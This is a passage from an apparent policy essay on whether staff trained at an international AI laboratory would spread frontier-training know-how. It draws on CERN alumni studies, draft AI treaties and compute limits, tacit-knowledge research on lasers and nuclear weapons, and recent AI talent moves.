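CERN is the obvious place to look for evidence, because thousands of young researchers have trained there and then left. Economists have mostly studied their pay, assuming that employers pay people more when they become more productive.

The most careful estimate comes from Delugas, Giffoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures*. They surveyed former CERN researchers between 2020 and 2022 and analyzed the actual salaries of 196 of them, all aged 40 or under, who had spent an average of 3.4 years there. They compared people with longer and shorter stays, adjusting for education, work experience, country and type of job. A stay of average length was associated with about 7% higher pay, or €5,400 a year, with a range of 2% to 10%.

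Delugas and colleagues had no control group of similar people who never went to CERN. If the most able researchers also tended to stay longest, their ability would account for some of the 7%. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from skill and how much from having a famous name on a CV, which helps the researcher without making her country more productive. Delugas and colleagues hoped to separate the two by looking at self-employed people, who have no employer to impress, but they found only three. They think skill is the likelier explanation because people who stayed longer also reported learning more.

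Older estimates were higher. STFC (2022), the British research council that manages the country's membership of CERN, put the gain for young British researchers at 12% over their careers, or £489 million in extra wages over ten years. Delugas and colleagues criticize an earlier study that reached about the same percentage by asking researchers, 40% of whom were still at CERN, how much more they expected to earn than other people, and then adding an assumed two or three percentage points. If the true gain were 7%, the British total would fall proportionally to about £285 million.

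*Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and still lower figure. Based on 437 answers, alumni put their own pay about 4% above that of peers with a similar education. In the same survey, 95% of respondents said CERN had helped their careers, but fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people with good memories of CERN were probably the most likely to reply. The researchers behind these estimates are also not entirely independent. One of Delugas's co-authors works at CERN, and the other three authors belong to a consultancy that helped write the 2026 assessment.

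A gain of 4% to 7% is worthwhile but modest for more than three years of training at one of the world's best laboratories. The figure for AI could be much larger. According to *Study on the career trajectories of people with a working experience at CERN* (2019), a large fraction of those who stopped working at or with CERN now work outside particle physics. A physicist who joins a bank brings programming and data analysis skills, which the bank could also get from other applicants. Marta would bring an AI company the skill it needs most, and few other applicants would have it. For the same reason, the other members would have more to lose. A national AI program may well compete with the joint laboratory, whereas a bank does not compete with CERN.

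The evidence on companies comes from a stronger study design. Rosemberg and colleagues took 815 firms that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 and matched them with firms of the same country, industry, size and type that had never supplied CERN. Within five years, the suppliers' turnover grew by an extra 14% and their employment by an extra 13%. Their stock of patents grew by an extra 15%, but this increase took about four years to appear, which is a long time in AI. Matching cannot rule out that CERN chose firms that were already improving faster in ways the data did not show. Still, the results suggest that members of an AI laboratory could gain skills through contracts as well as through returning staff, particularly if the laboratory hired companies to do much of the work, as Intelsat did.

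New companies play a smaller role. CERN reports that startups in its Venture Connect program raised 5.6 million Swiss francs in 2025, which would be a small investment round for a single AI company.

Countries that do not pay for CERN also get some of the benefit. Firms in non-member states win only 2% to 3% of its orders, but Rosemberg and colleagues estimate that these states receive about 13% of the economic value those orders create, largely because CERN's suppliers buy parts and materials there. Non-members can also benefit from techniques developed with CERN's help. CERN helped the chip-design company CEVA compress neural networks so that they run on less power, and CEVA built the resulting algorithms into products that it licenses to clients including Samsung and Sony. Those two clients are based in Korea and Japan, which are not members of CERN, and they did not have to recruit a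 CERN engineer to benefit.

Researchers don't reliably go home either. Of the 196 whom Delugas and colleagues studied, 45 worked in Switzerland, one of CERN's two host countries, compared with 22 in Germany, 7 in Poland and 3 in Portugal. Another 15 worked in the United States, which is not a member, almost as many as the 16 in France. The same might happen in an AI partnership, since Abecassis and colleagues want fewer main sites than there are member states. The host countries would then have the best chance of keeping the people whom all the members had paid to train.

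Crescenzi, Piazza and Gutleber (2024), in *Harnessing Big Science*, conclude that CERN attracts talent from all over the world but that "return patterns remain too narrow". They say this is because former staff find better pay and careers outside their home regions, want to be near well-known universities, and have lost touch with people at home. They recommend fellowships and financial incentives to return, and mentoring schemes so that those who stay abroad can still pass on what they know. An AI engineer would probably also want a large training run to work on, which many of the members most eager to have her back could not offer.

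## The view that limits belong on national programs, not on people

Marta can rescue a large training run only if her country has one. Under some proposals, states would agree to keep their national programs below a certain size unless other members allowed more. Inspectors would visit data centers instead of questioning engineers. Marta could go home, take any job she liked and tell her new colleagues whatever she knew, because they could not lawfully use it to build a frontier model.

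Chips are much easier to police than people. Treaty drafters usually set the limit in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about 10^15 operations a second for an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about four months on 100,000 chips, while someone with 16 chips would need about 2,000 years. The 100,000 chips would cost around $3 billion at 2025 prices.

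A limit on national programs would still affect Marta's career. She could work for anyone, but the job she does best might exist only at the joint laboratory. That would probably keep more people there, so fewer would return to national programs even without a rule against leaving.

### Forethought's draft treaty

Forethought's draft treaty of January 2026 would set up an organization called Intelsat for AGI, which would pay one or more AI companies to build AGI. Its nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Forethought calls the draft a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

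A member could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the organization approved. The member would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Forethought's summary of the plan is stricter than the treaty text. Under the summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project.

Under the summary, a returnee like Marta could not work on a frontier run at home, but under the treaty text, her government might get permission to train a very large model for chemistry and hire her to keep the training running. The overseers would then have to judge whether the model could also do AI research. That could be difficult, because a model that is very good at science and programming is probably useful for AI research too.

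Members could train any model they liked below 10^27 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. A national program could therefore use up to about 250 times as much compute on a model without asking anyone, and its returnees could use nearly everything they had learned.

Countries outside the organization would also benefit from staying below the limit. A non-member would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably not tried to exceed 10^27 FLOP without permission and had not attacked members. It would receive a share of the profits, could pay to use models the organization had opened to outsiders, and could trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and would cut off all AI-related trade with countries not in good standing. The draft lists the right to buy frontier chips (H100s or better) only as a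 benefit of membership.

The treaty text puts no duties on individual staff. A non-member could hire fifty former project staff and remain in good standing, as long as it kept its own training runs small.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and enforcement decisions would need two-thirds, so it could block enforcement of the limit against an American program. The draft also lets the organization change the 10^27 threshold and does not list this among the major decisions that need two-thirds. If a simple majority is enough, the United States could raise the limit alone.

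The other founding members would have kill switches for the project's data centers, half of which would be on American soil. The switches would help if Washington tried to seize the project, but they would not stop an American national program that ran on other chips.

### What other proposals ask of researchers

MAGIC, the proposal for a single worldwide facility, was stricter about both training and staff. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) wanted governments to ban training runs above about 10^24 FLOP outside the facility, a threshold they chose to fit the frontier models of the time. Cloud companies would refuse larger jobs, and member states would track chips and restrict their export. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, explains that a global cap would let MAGIC's researchers work without being caught in a race.

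Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to have compartments, lifestyle monitoring and a ban on similar work after staff left, even though making rival projects illegal worldwide might have allowed staff to come and go freely. One danger they describe helps explain why. MAGIC might make AI safer by finding ways to get the same capability from a smaller, more understandable model. If such a method became public, someone could use it to make the largest existing models much more powerful. They therefore wanted MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

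Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further. Their draft agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the halt. There would be no joint laboratory at the start, although a globally monitored development project is among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

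The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the code may contain only techniques from an approved list. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise make up for the missing compute. A technical body would sort sensitive work into research that governments must monitor and research they must ban. The ban covers doing, teaching, supervising and publishing the research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the technical body could track where those people were employed. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000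 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

Keeping a training run running probably does not count as research under these rules, so Marta could work on an approved run. Inspectors could spot the laboratory's unpublished data recipe in the code if she added it, but they would find no trace of her recognizing a failing chip from the shape of a graph. The draft therefore restricts the algorithmic insights a returnee brings much more effectively than her tacit knowledge.

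Of these three proposals, only Forethought's lets researchers move freely, and its training limit is a thousand times higher than those in the other two. This is odd, because free movement of staff would seem to call for tighter limits on training.

Another proposal is to stop keeping research secret. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under an agreement called Plan A, which regulates development but lets everyone see the research. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* explains that outsiders could read the training code and repeat the experiments, while the model weights would stay secret. Like EFAI's promise of open science, this openness would leave returnees few secrets to take home.

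Openness would also help inspectors, since people at competing companies could notice when someone broke the rules. But Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that the companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Governments could still agree to ban a method they found alarming, but by then researchers everywhere might have learned it.

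### A country that leaves keeps its returnees

An agreement can stop a national program from training frontier models without removing its ability to start again. Suppose two countries decide on the same day to train a frontier model, and only the first has belonged to a joint laboratory. Membership would have prepared the first country to do this without the laboratory. Under Forethought's rules, it has been free to buy frontier chips. It has engineers who have worked on the largest training runs in the world, and it can call home everyone still on secondment at the laboratory. The second country may have neither the chips nor anyone who has attempted a run of that size.

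In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modeled how quickly a country could break out of a pause. In his example, a leading country has stopped, and a follower six months behind secretly continues. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing ideas from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, so it slows down and needs about 12 months to catch up.

In the simplest version of the model, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months. Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio, at the time the leader stops, of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research. A six-month gap and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9. Gan does not discuss returnees, but they would presumably speed up the follower's own research. If they doubled its pace and nothing else changed, u would halve and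 catching up would take about eight months instead of 12.

A pause also becomes easier to break over time, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's full model, where compute doubles every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, while the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

Faster catch-up leaves inspectors less time to find a cheater, so the countries have to pay for more inspection. Eventually the inspection costs more than they gain from the pause. This happens after about 19 months in Gan's main example, and after eight months in a variant where the follower depends less on copying and its own research is about twice as fast.

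Gan had no evidence for the values he assumed each country puts on winning and cooperating, so these figures are not forecasts. But the mechanism seems sound, and it would apply to a joint laboratory whose members were gaining both chips and returnees.

If the treaty requires notice, a country that withdraws openly gives the others some warning. Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommended four months' notice. He considered a hypothetical country outside the agreement that had acquired enough chips for a frontier run and was starting to build a data center. The fastest data center project of this kind so far took about four months, and he wanted members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country.

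Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, because they worry more about the country that leaves. During that year, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would also deal with the returnees, who could not train a frontier model without hardware. But it is hard to imagine a great power complying. The draft permits withdrawal only when a country decides that its supreme interests are in danger, which is when it would most want to keep its chips.

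Scher and colleagues mention some methods that don't rely on the cooperation of a member that leaves. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or members could make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Members could also put important data centers in other countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these methods would have to cover the national programs' chips, because a member that left would use those to restart.

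### The same limit allows more each year

A FLOP limit restricts how much computation goes into a model, while members mostly worry about what the model can do. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a run of 10^27 FLOP achieves what used to take 2 × 10^27. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a fixed limit L allows what once took L × r^t. Finke concludes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development by itself.

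Scher and colleagues, like Aschenbrenner, put r at about 3. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since suggested it might be 60 for programs that are catching up. The table applies the threefold rate to a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP when the agreement begins.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 100,000 |
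| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1,200 |

Cheating becomes easier to hide as the number of chips needed to reach the original danger level falls. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 would be quite hard to find. By the third or fourth year, a secret program could therefore reach that danger level in a building inspectors might miss.

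Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would weaken a compute limit before anyone had time to change it.

Returnees speed up AI progress in their own countries without breaking any rule on training. If the laboratory keeps inventing more efficient methods, each new group of returnees will let the national programs do more with their permitted compute.

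How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Forethought wants the project to stay well ahead of its competitors so that it can slow down, and suggests training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise be run. If the laboratory and the national programs all use the same better methods, the one with the most compute still leads. But if members want to keep a particular capability, such as help with designing a novel pathogen, out of national programs, a lead does not help them, because those programs will eventually reach that capability under a fixed limit.

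### Whether limits and inspections can keep up

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve, which all three proposals allow. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need American and Chinese consent.

At the threefold rate, Forethought's limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP after five years just to hold capability steady. Members would then need permission to train any model that took more compute than DeepSeek-R1. Companies that had been training such models legally would object, and so would their governments. If methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to worry about. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main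 reason for restricting research.

Someone also has to measure how much methods have improved. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body do this by testing models from approved runs. Those tests would miss an unpublished method a national program learned from a returnee and kept out of its declared runs. The laboratory could tell inspectors what its departing staff knew about efficient training, so that the inspectors could set the limit on the assumption that a program uses the best methods available. National programs with worse methods would then complain, reasonably, that the limit was too low for them.

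Monitoring chips is a better answer to the restart problem, because even the best engineers cannot train a frontier model without hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China could jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centers that both countries audit. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. They estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and say that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

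If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the remaining 1% would still be 200,000. They would presumably be scattered among many owners, and a government would have trouble gathering them without anyone noticing. But by the third year in the table, a secret program would need fewer than 2% of these 200,000.

Returnees might help with monitoring, because they know what a frontier training run looks like and some of them would be alarmed to find a secret one in their own country. The draft by Scher and colleagues protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. A laboratory that had trained its staff to say nothing about their work might receive fewer such reports from them.

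The remaining reply is that members would have less reason to run their own frontier programs. This is probably right for many small countries, since running one was never a realistic option for them.

It is less clear that the financial benefits would persuade anyone else. Forethought's proposal divides 5% of the project's equity equally among countries in good standing and another 5% among them by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 2% of the world's people would receive about $126 million of every $100 billion in profit. Governments would welcome the money, but one that expected its military future to depend on AI would be unlikely to give up a national program for it.

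Better terms can still make cheating less attractive. In Gan's example, a country values mutual restraint at 2.5 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement becomes safer and the value of restraint rises to 2.6. This small increase extends the period in which the agreement can hold from about 19 months to more than 25.

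## How much training skill exists only in people

If most of the skill needed to train a frontier model exists only in people, it spreads mainly through departing staff. Who goes home matters much less if most of it can be written down, because a joint laboratory can then lock up the documents or share them with its members. Marta's ability to spot a failing chip may or may not be something that can be written down.

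The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had political reasons to like the idea. He feared government planning of science, and if a scientist's knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, the state would have to leave scientists alone. His motives don't make him wrong, but they are a good reason to test the idea against what happens when people try to copy a technique without help from its inventors.

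### The laser that nobody built from the instructions

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how a new kind of gas laser spread to Britain after a Canadian defense laboratory announced it in 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Lasers suited his purpose because it is easy to tell whether someone has learned to build one by checking whether it works.

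Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and staff exchanges with others that had already succeeded. Two people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself. By this logic, Marta could teach her colleagues at home, but the official who had only read her reports could not.

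Collins traced 12 transfers of know-how between laboratories. Only four involved a person who moved for a long period, and visits and calls were enough for the other eight. So a skill that exists only in people can spread without anyone changing jobs, and a rule about where returning staff may work next would not cover their phone calls.

*Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, gives an example of what the documents left out. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a large capacitor close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but did not give the length of the wire between them, so someone who had only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire would then be too long for the laser to work.

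Experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory gave others the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one group tried and found impossible. An American laboratory used pieces of aluminum banister rail instead, and they worked perfectly.

Secrecy caused some of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. The scientists could have written down the details they withheld, so the study probably overstates how much of the skill was tacit.

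### Which parts of a skill resist writing

Collins separated these cases in a later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000). A team in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, a property physicists call Q, and reported values of up to 4 × 10^8. For about 20 years, nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 5 × 10^7.

In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still could not get a high value. The Russian physicist came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work they measured more than 10^8. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

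The Glasgow physicists said that they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a result after a morning of similar readings, while their visitor would go on making tiny changes for days. They also learned to save time by using a weaker vacuum for trial runs. Both lessons are easy to put into words once someone has noticed them. (Weak contacts between Russian and Western scientists also contributed to the delay, so tacit knowledge does not account for all 20 years.)

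Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that people pass on in person. The examples from AI training in the table are hypothetical.

| Collins's term | Why a document does not contain it | What it might be in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or has no space to print it | The recipe for mixing training data |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not think to mention it, and the learner does not know to ask | Which three of 200 graphs to watch overnight |
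| Ostensive | Someone has to point at it | The shape of a spike that a faulty chip causes |
| Unrecognized | The expert does it without realizing that it matters | A habit of restarting machines in an order that happens to clear a fault |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | A feeling for which half-finished experiment deserves more compute |

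A laboratory can guard a data recipe like other secrets. A colleague who sat beside Marta for a month could probably write down which graphs she watches and collect labeled pictures of the spikes. Her unconscious habits and her research judgment would be much harder to extract.

Collins saw no sign that uncognizable knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both teams already shared a scientific background. This is encouraging for a national program that already employs good machine-learning engineers, because they mostly lack skills that a visitor could show them in a few weeks. A country without such engineers would have far more to learn from a returnee and would find it harder to learn.

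### Can a skill die out?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb design also depends on tacit knowledge, so the world could lose the skill. If all design work stopped for perhaps two generations, everyone who had the skill would die. A country that wanted the bomb again would still have the diagrams but would have to repeat much of the original work of invention.

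The two sociologists used the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories, and the record of how other countries got the bomb. According to the version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for Los Alamos provided for only 43 people, including secretaries, because the physics seemed largely settled. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. Many of them worked on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

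By the 1980s, designers had computer models with up to a million lines of code, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the actual explosive yield. They relied on judgment for the rest. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one interviewee counted only about 50 good designers in the country. Another tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer knew, but found it impossible because the knowledge changed too much. Marta's troubleshooting guide might go out of date in the same way.

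A second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952. Its staff could read the Los Alamos documents, but few had designed a bomb. Their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the bomb was still standing, and they had no success until 1955. However, they had chosen new designs, so the failures also reflect their ambition. Soviet designers tried to copy an American bomb from a detailed description and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, although they also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

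The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed may have exaggerated the role of judgment. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the need for tests to develop judgment is a good argument against a ban. But laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny that judgment mattered. A more serious problem for the theory of tacit knowledge is that the first tests of all the later nuclear powers seem to have worked, even in countries that had nobody from an earlier program. Dennis sensibly concludes from this record that a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop.

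Skills can also turn into products. Biologists once depended on the one technician in their laboratory with "golden hands" to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, but now they buy a machine to do it. AI engineers likewise download software for jobs that their predecessors had to work out for themselves.

Engineers can copy an AI program exactly, unlike a laser or a bomb. A team with a laboratory's code, data and chips could probably repeat its last training run without Marta, because the copied program would have no hidden flaw like a wire of the wrong length. They would need her when something broke, or when they wanted to train a larger model and the old settings no longer worked. But a law-abiding returnee arrives without the code, so she and her new colleagues would have to make thousands of small choices again, and her experience would help them avoid many of the bad ones.

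### What companies get when they hire

Companies treat experienced researchers as extremely valuable. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, describes enormous pay packages and constant movement among a small group of people. Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper both left Google, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. It would be hard to explain why competitors bid so much for researchers if their published papers contained everything important.

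But high pay does not show that the skill is tacit. A company may be paying for talent, for a famous name that attracts other recruits, or for secrets. Apple, which has lost more than 400 employees to OpenAI, is suing the company, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of applicants. Junior research scientists have not yet had time to see dozens of loss spikes, but even they earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

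A better test is whether a company's models improve after it hires someone. The closest recent parallel to a returnee is Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had studied in Beijing. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

Yao rebuilt Tencent's training framework soon after he arrived, according to the Korean newspaper article *텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개* (김, 2026). *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (郑, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he also threw out a lot of training data that did nothing for the model and had the model's developers work with the team behind Tencent's consumer app. The same report describes the AI team paying less attention to public leaderboards and concentrating on what users experienced.

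None of this required an OpenAI secret. Everyone in the field knows that bad data harms training, but someone who has worked at a leading laboratory may be better at judging which data is bad, and may also have the standing to throw it out. The Glasgow physicists learned something similar from their Russian visitor.

The results came fairly quickly. Tencent released a preview of a new model, Hy3, in April 2026 and the finished version in July. In tests based on real user logs, the finished version made half as many common-sense errors as the preview. That comparison is weak evidence of Yao's effect, since he was in charge of both. In June he was still answering concerns that Tencent lagged behind (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). By November, Tencent (2026) ranked its next model, Hy4, among the world's leading open-source models. Later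 that month, the team behind Hy4 acknowledged in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* that the model still had a lot of room for improvement, especially in post-training.

Yao's arrival probably helped, but it is impossible to tell how much. 김 notes that Tencent set up new departments for AI infrastructure, data and data computing the month it hired him. It later put more computing power into post-training. A rich company that reorganized its research and spent more on it might have improved under any competent chief scientist. Someone returning to a national program may need similar authority and money to make much difference. Marta, as one engineer among 300, would probably have less effect.

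Yao also attracted a former colleague, Yonglong Tian, another former OpenAI researcher, who joined Tencent in the summer of 2026. By September he was head of its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). It is too early to judge what he has achieved there. But if a senior returnee can persuade former colleagues to follow, a joint laboratory could lose a working group rather than one person.

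Part of the skill of training models belongs to teams. The bomb designers' judgment was partly collective, because senior designers checked the work of junior ones and no design went into production without intensive review. According to Axios, AI research also depends on trust and on people who have worked together for a long time. Meta spent heavily on star researchers for its superintelligence group, and several of them soon left. In April 2026, Epoch AI still thought it too early to judge what the hiring spree had achieved. Still, a program that hires stars cannot count on them staying long enough to teach anyone.

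### How fast outsiders have copied AI results

Some laboratories have caught up with the leader quickly without hiring any of its staff, which would be unlikely if training skill existed mostly in people. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. The team knew the general outline of the design, but DeepMind did not publish the exact architecture or training methods until the day RoseTTAFold came out.

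On a standard test of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The academics who built RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute, which may explain some of the gap, and tricks they had not discovered may explain some more. They were also already experts on proteins, which may have helped them, just as the British laser builders needed fewer visits if they had worked on related equipment.

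Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several competitors had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks after the announcement to reproduce the method. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that tacit knowledge was unnecessary, because Anthropic's engineers already had plenty from years of training large models. They lacked the idea, and perhaps the certainty that it would work.

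That certainty can help a lot. A physicist told Collins that nobody would have had the patience to get a certain type of laser going without knowing that it could work. When OpenAI released o1, it showed every competitor that such a model could work. A joint laboratory would do the same whenever it released a model with a new ability, whatever it did about departing staff.

These examples are biased, however, because people remember the breakthroughs that outsiders copied and may never hear about a trick that a company has kept secret for three years. Copying also still takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI points out that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, although they can read everything their competitors publish. Some of those experiments must be attempts at something new, but in others the companies presumably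 rediscover what an engineer at a leading company could have told them. A returnee would save a program many such experiments.

### How much an insider knows

One can also value a returnee by how far her knowledge is ahead of the public's. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the safety organization Redwood Research, Buck guesses that the private information from a job at a frontier AI company is about as useful as seeing now everything he would learn as an outsider over the next 2.5 months. AI company staff he asked gave similar answers.

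One of his reasons is that he doubts the companies have much "secret sauce". Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He admits that the open developers' methods may be further behind than their models, because they probably trained those models partly on the outputs of stronger ones.

Buck's figure of 2.5 months ahead of the public probably understates how much it matters where a returnee goes. He was measuring what helps to make AI go well, and he explicitly treats a trade secret as unimportant if it has no bearing on safety, so a recipe that cut training costs by a third would count for very little. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he regularly talks to company researchers, some of whom tell him things that sound like leaks. A ministry in a country with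 no frontier company lacks such contacts, so it would gain more from an insider than he would.

The crystal ball also wouldn't give Marta's colleagues any practice. It would show them which methods were going to work, but they would still have to learn how to rescue a failing run. Buck's estimate therefore covers only part of a returnee's algorithmic insights and almost none of her tacit knowledge.

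### What happens when AI agents run the experiments

All this evidence comes from laboratories where people did most of the work. In April 2026, Epoch AI said frontier companies' gains from using their own AIs for research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Watching a large training run, which someone has to do day and night, is an obvious part of Marta's job to hand over to AI agents.

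An agent that watches a run can record the graphs it looked at, the cause it suspected, what it did and whether the loss came down again. After forty spikes, the laboratory has forty complete case histories and can train its next agent on them without anyone having to put the lesson into words. In the 1990s, MacKenzie described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to building human skill into machines, which was true as long as programmers had to write the rules themselves. A neural network can learn to recognize a faulty chip from examples, much as Marta did.

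The skill would then be in logs and model weights, which a laboratory knows how to guard, so people who want to contain know-how should welcome this. Returning staff could not take home skills they had never practiced. Marta would handle only the few spikes the agents couldn't fix, and a younger colleague might finish a three-year secondment without ever having rescued a run alone.

Theft would become more dangerous, though. A spy who copied the agent would get everyone's experience, instead of the one engineer's experience they would get by recruiting Marta, and could keep using all of it indefinitely.

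Members who joined to train their own people would lose part of what they had paid for, and would probably ask for a copy of the agent instead. The other members could refuse, or let them use it only on the laboratory's servers. They could then cut off a member that misbehaved, whereas they could not stop an engineer who had gone home from using skills learned at the laboratory.

Agents may find it harder to learn which new ideas deserve a large experiment than to learn how to fix loss spikes. Loss spikes are common, and it soon becomes clear whether a fix has worked. But a laboratory can run only a few very large experiments, so its logs would contain far fewer examples of decisions about which ideas to test at that scale. A researcher who makes those decisions well could still take that skill back to a national program.

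Agents could also make half-remembered secrets more valuable. Suppose the laboratory's data recipe involves six choices with four options each, and the options affect one another. Testing every combination would take 4,096 experiments. If a returnee remembers four of the six choices, only 16 experiments remain, and agents could run those overnight. Real teams search more efficiently than this, so the saving would be smaller. But a national program with good agents and some spare chips could reconstruct much of what a returnee had forgotten or never fully understood, including work from compartments she had only heard about.

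A program that can buy such agents will also have less need for Marta's skill. According to Axios, some researchers already worry that automation will reduce their bargaining power, and they want to earn as much as they can before it does. The same motive would make it harder for a joint laboratory to keep its staff over the next few years, while they still have skills that competitors cannot get from a machine.

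Buck expects company insiders' information advantage to shrink in the short term, because competition forces companies to release their models quickly. But if one company's AIs speed up its research enough to give it a secure lead, it can keep new models to itself, and gossip about its work may stop reaching outsiders. An employee who left then would know about methods that nobody outside had heard of, even if she had never worked on a training run.

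## How long the know-how stays useful, and what it is worth without chips

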